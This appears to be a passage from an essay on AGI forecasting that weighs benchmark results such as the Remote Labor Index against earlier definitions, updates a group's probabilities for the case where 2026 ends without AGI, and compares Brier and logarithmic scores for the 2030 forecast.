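The 2022 definition depends on AI's effect on the world, and the Remote Labor Index provides indirect evidence of that effect. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the index's makers collected 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. An AI agent attempts each project, and human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

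When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's model Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, its successor Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while the next-best model scored only about 21%, according to a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best score had doubled about four times in thirteen months, partly because of better software around the models.

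The best AI still fails to match the professional on most of the projects, and even a perfect score would not show that it could replace workers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Much of a real job is finding out what needs doing, remembering what happened last month and dealing with colleagues. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

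AGI has therefore not arrived under the 2022 definition. AI can't yet do all the work it would do in the Foundation's hypothetical scenario, and it hasn't transformed the world in some other way.

Whether the 2023 definition, read "in spirit", has been met is more debatable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Few people in the top 5% for general knowledge could do either, even with experts to consult. A forecaster who took AGI to mean pure intellectual ability could reasonably say that it is already here, but one who also expected it to be a competent employee could not.

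### What follows if 2026 ends without AGI?

Suppose AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026, and we learn nothing else. The 10% chance that the group gave to its arrival by then has gone, so we remove it from each later forecast and divide by the 90% that remains:

new probability = (old probability − 10%) / (100% − 10%)

For 2030, this is 21/90, or about 23%. The other forecasts change less:

| | January 2023 | If 2026 ends without AGI |
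|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 31% | 23% |
| By 2050 | 63% | 59% |
| By 2100 | 81% | 79% |
| Median year | 2041 | About 2044 |

The new median is the year when the original forecast reaches 55%, which is the first 10% plus half of the remaining 90%. The group's average forecast was 50% by 2041 and 63% by 2050, and a straight line between them reaches 55% in 2044. The median was 18 years away at the start of 2023, and the new one would still be about 18 years away at the end of 2026.

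The forecasters' probabilities would change by different amounts. F8's forecast for 2030, the lowest of the group, would fall from 20% to 11%. F1 had given AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, so most of F1's 39% for 2030 was for years after 2026. F1's new figure would be between 32% and 39%, depending on how much of that 10% fell before 2027.

### Why 23% is not a forecast for today

This calculation takes into account only that AGI did not arrive in the past four years. It leaves out how much progress AI made in that time, and rapid progress is more likely if AGI arrives by 2030 than if it takes until 2060.

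If the progress since 2023 was 1.5 times as likely in a world with AGI by 2030 as in one without, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability from 23% back to 31%. A ratio of three would raise it to 48%. Nobody can measure this ratio exactly, but even weak evidence of fast progress would cancel the fall from 31% to 23%.

The best evidence that progress has been surprisingly fast is a comparison of forecasts with results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of them, including Todd's own:

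| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
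| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster underestimated the results by even more. Superforecasters and the general public expected the slowest progress, and AI experts were somewhat more accurate. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

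Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts that were too low. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd predicted a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also misinterpreted test scores. When a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a tiny gain on a hard test can be a sign that large ones are close.

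Several of the questions came from a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which chose them in advance, so Todd could not simply pick the ones that forecasters got wrong. But the misses are not independent, because if AI improves faster than expected, it will beat forecasts of maths, programming and revenue together. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The record is therefore a stronger reason to expect early AGI if AGI means intellectual ability than if it means a transformed economy.

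People who follow AI closely disagree about how far to move their forecasts. In November 2026, METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic led the AI Futures Project and others to bring their dates forward sharply. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction but thought some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz put the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and complained that many people should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had already described how fast they were moving.

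### The forecasting panel of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the same panel when AGI would arrive. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, compared with Samotsvety's 2041.

The panel's definition of AGI is very demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a system must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their colleagues. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. Finally, more than half of the panel must agree that AGI exists, which could happen well after it first does.

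The panel's medians also leave out the futures in which AGI does not arrive before 2100. Both groups thought there was an 80% chance that it would, so the typical expert gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Samotsvety's figure for 2050, after the adjustment for 2026, is 59%. If we count only the futures in which AGI arrives between 2027 and 2100, Samotsvety's median falls in about 2038. That is 9 to 12 years before the panel's medians, compared with 6 to 9 years using the published dates. The panel's harder definition of AGI could account for much of the gap.

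The panel may also have been too cautious. It forecast METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, for the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's model Mythos, so most of the increase that the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

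### How the 2030 forecast will score

The group's 31% for 2030 is the first of its main forecasts that anyone will be able to score. The table shows the possible Brier scores, with the highest and lowest individual forecasts and the 1% from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament:

| Forecast of AGI by 2030 | Score if it arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (F6) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
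| 31% (group average) | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 20% (F8) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1% (tournament superforecasters) | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

The group will beat the superforecasters by 0.50 if AGI arrives and lose to them by 0.10 if it does not. If AGI arrives, the group's score will be 0.48, which would normally be poor and is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50%. The group would still beat the superforecasters because, although both thought AGI was unlikely, the superforecasters gave it a lower probability.

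Another common method, the logarithmic score, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If AGI arrives by 2030, the group scores 1.17 and the superforecasters 4.61. If it does not, the scores are 0.37 and 0.01. With this method, the group's forecast has the better expected score if the true chance of AGI by 2030 is above about 10%, compared with 16% under the previous method.
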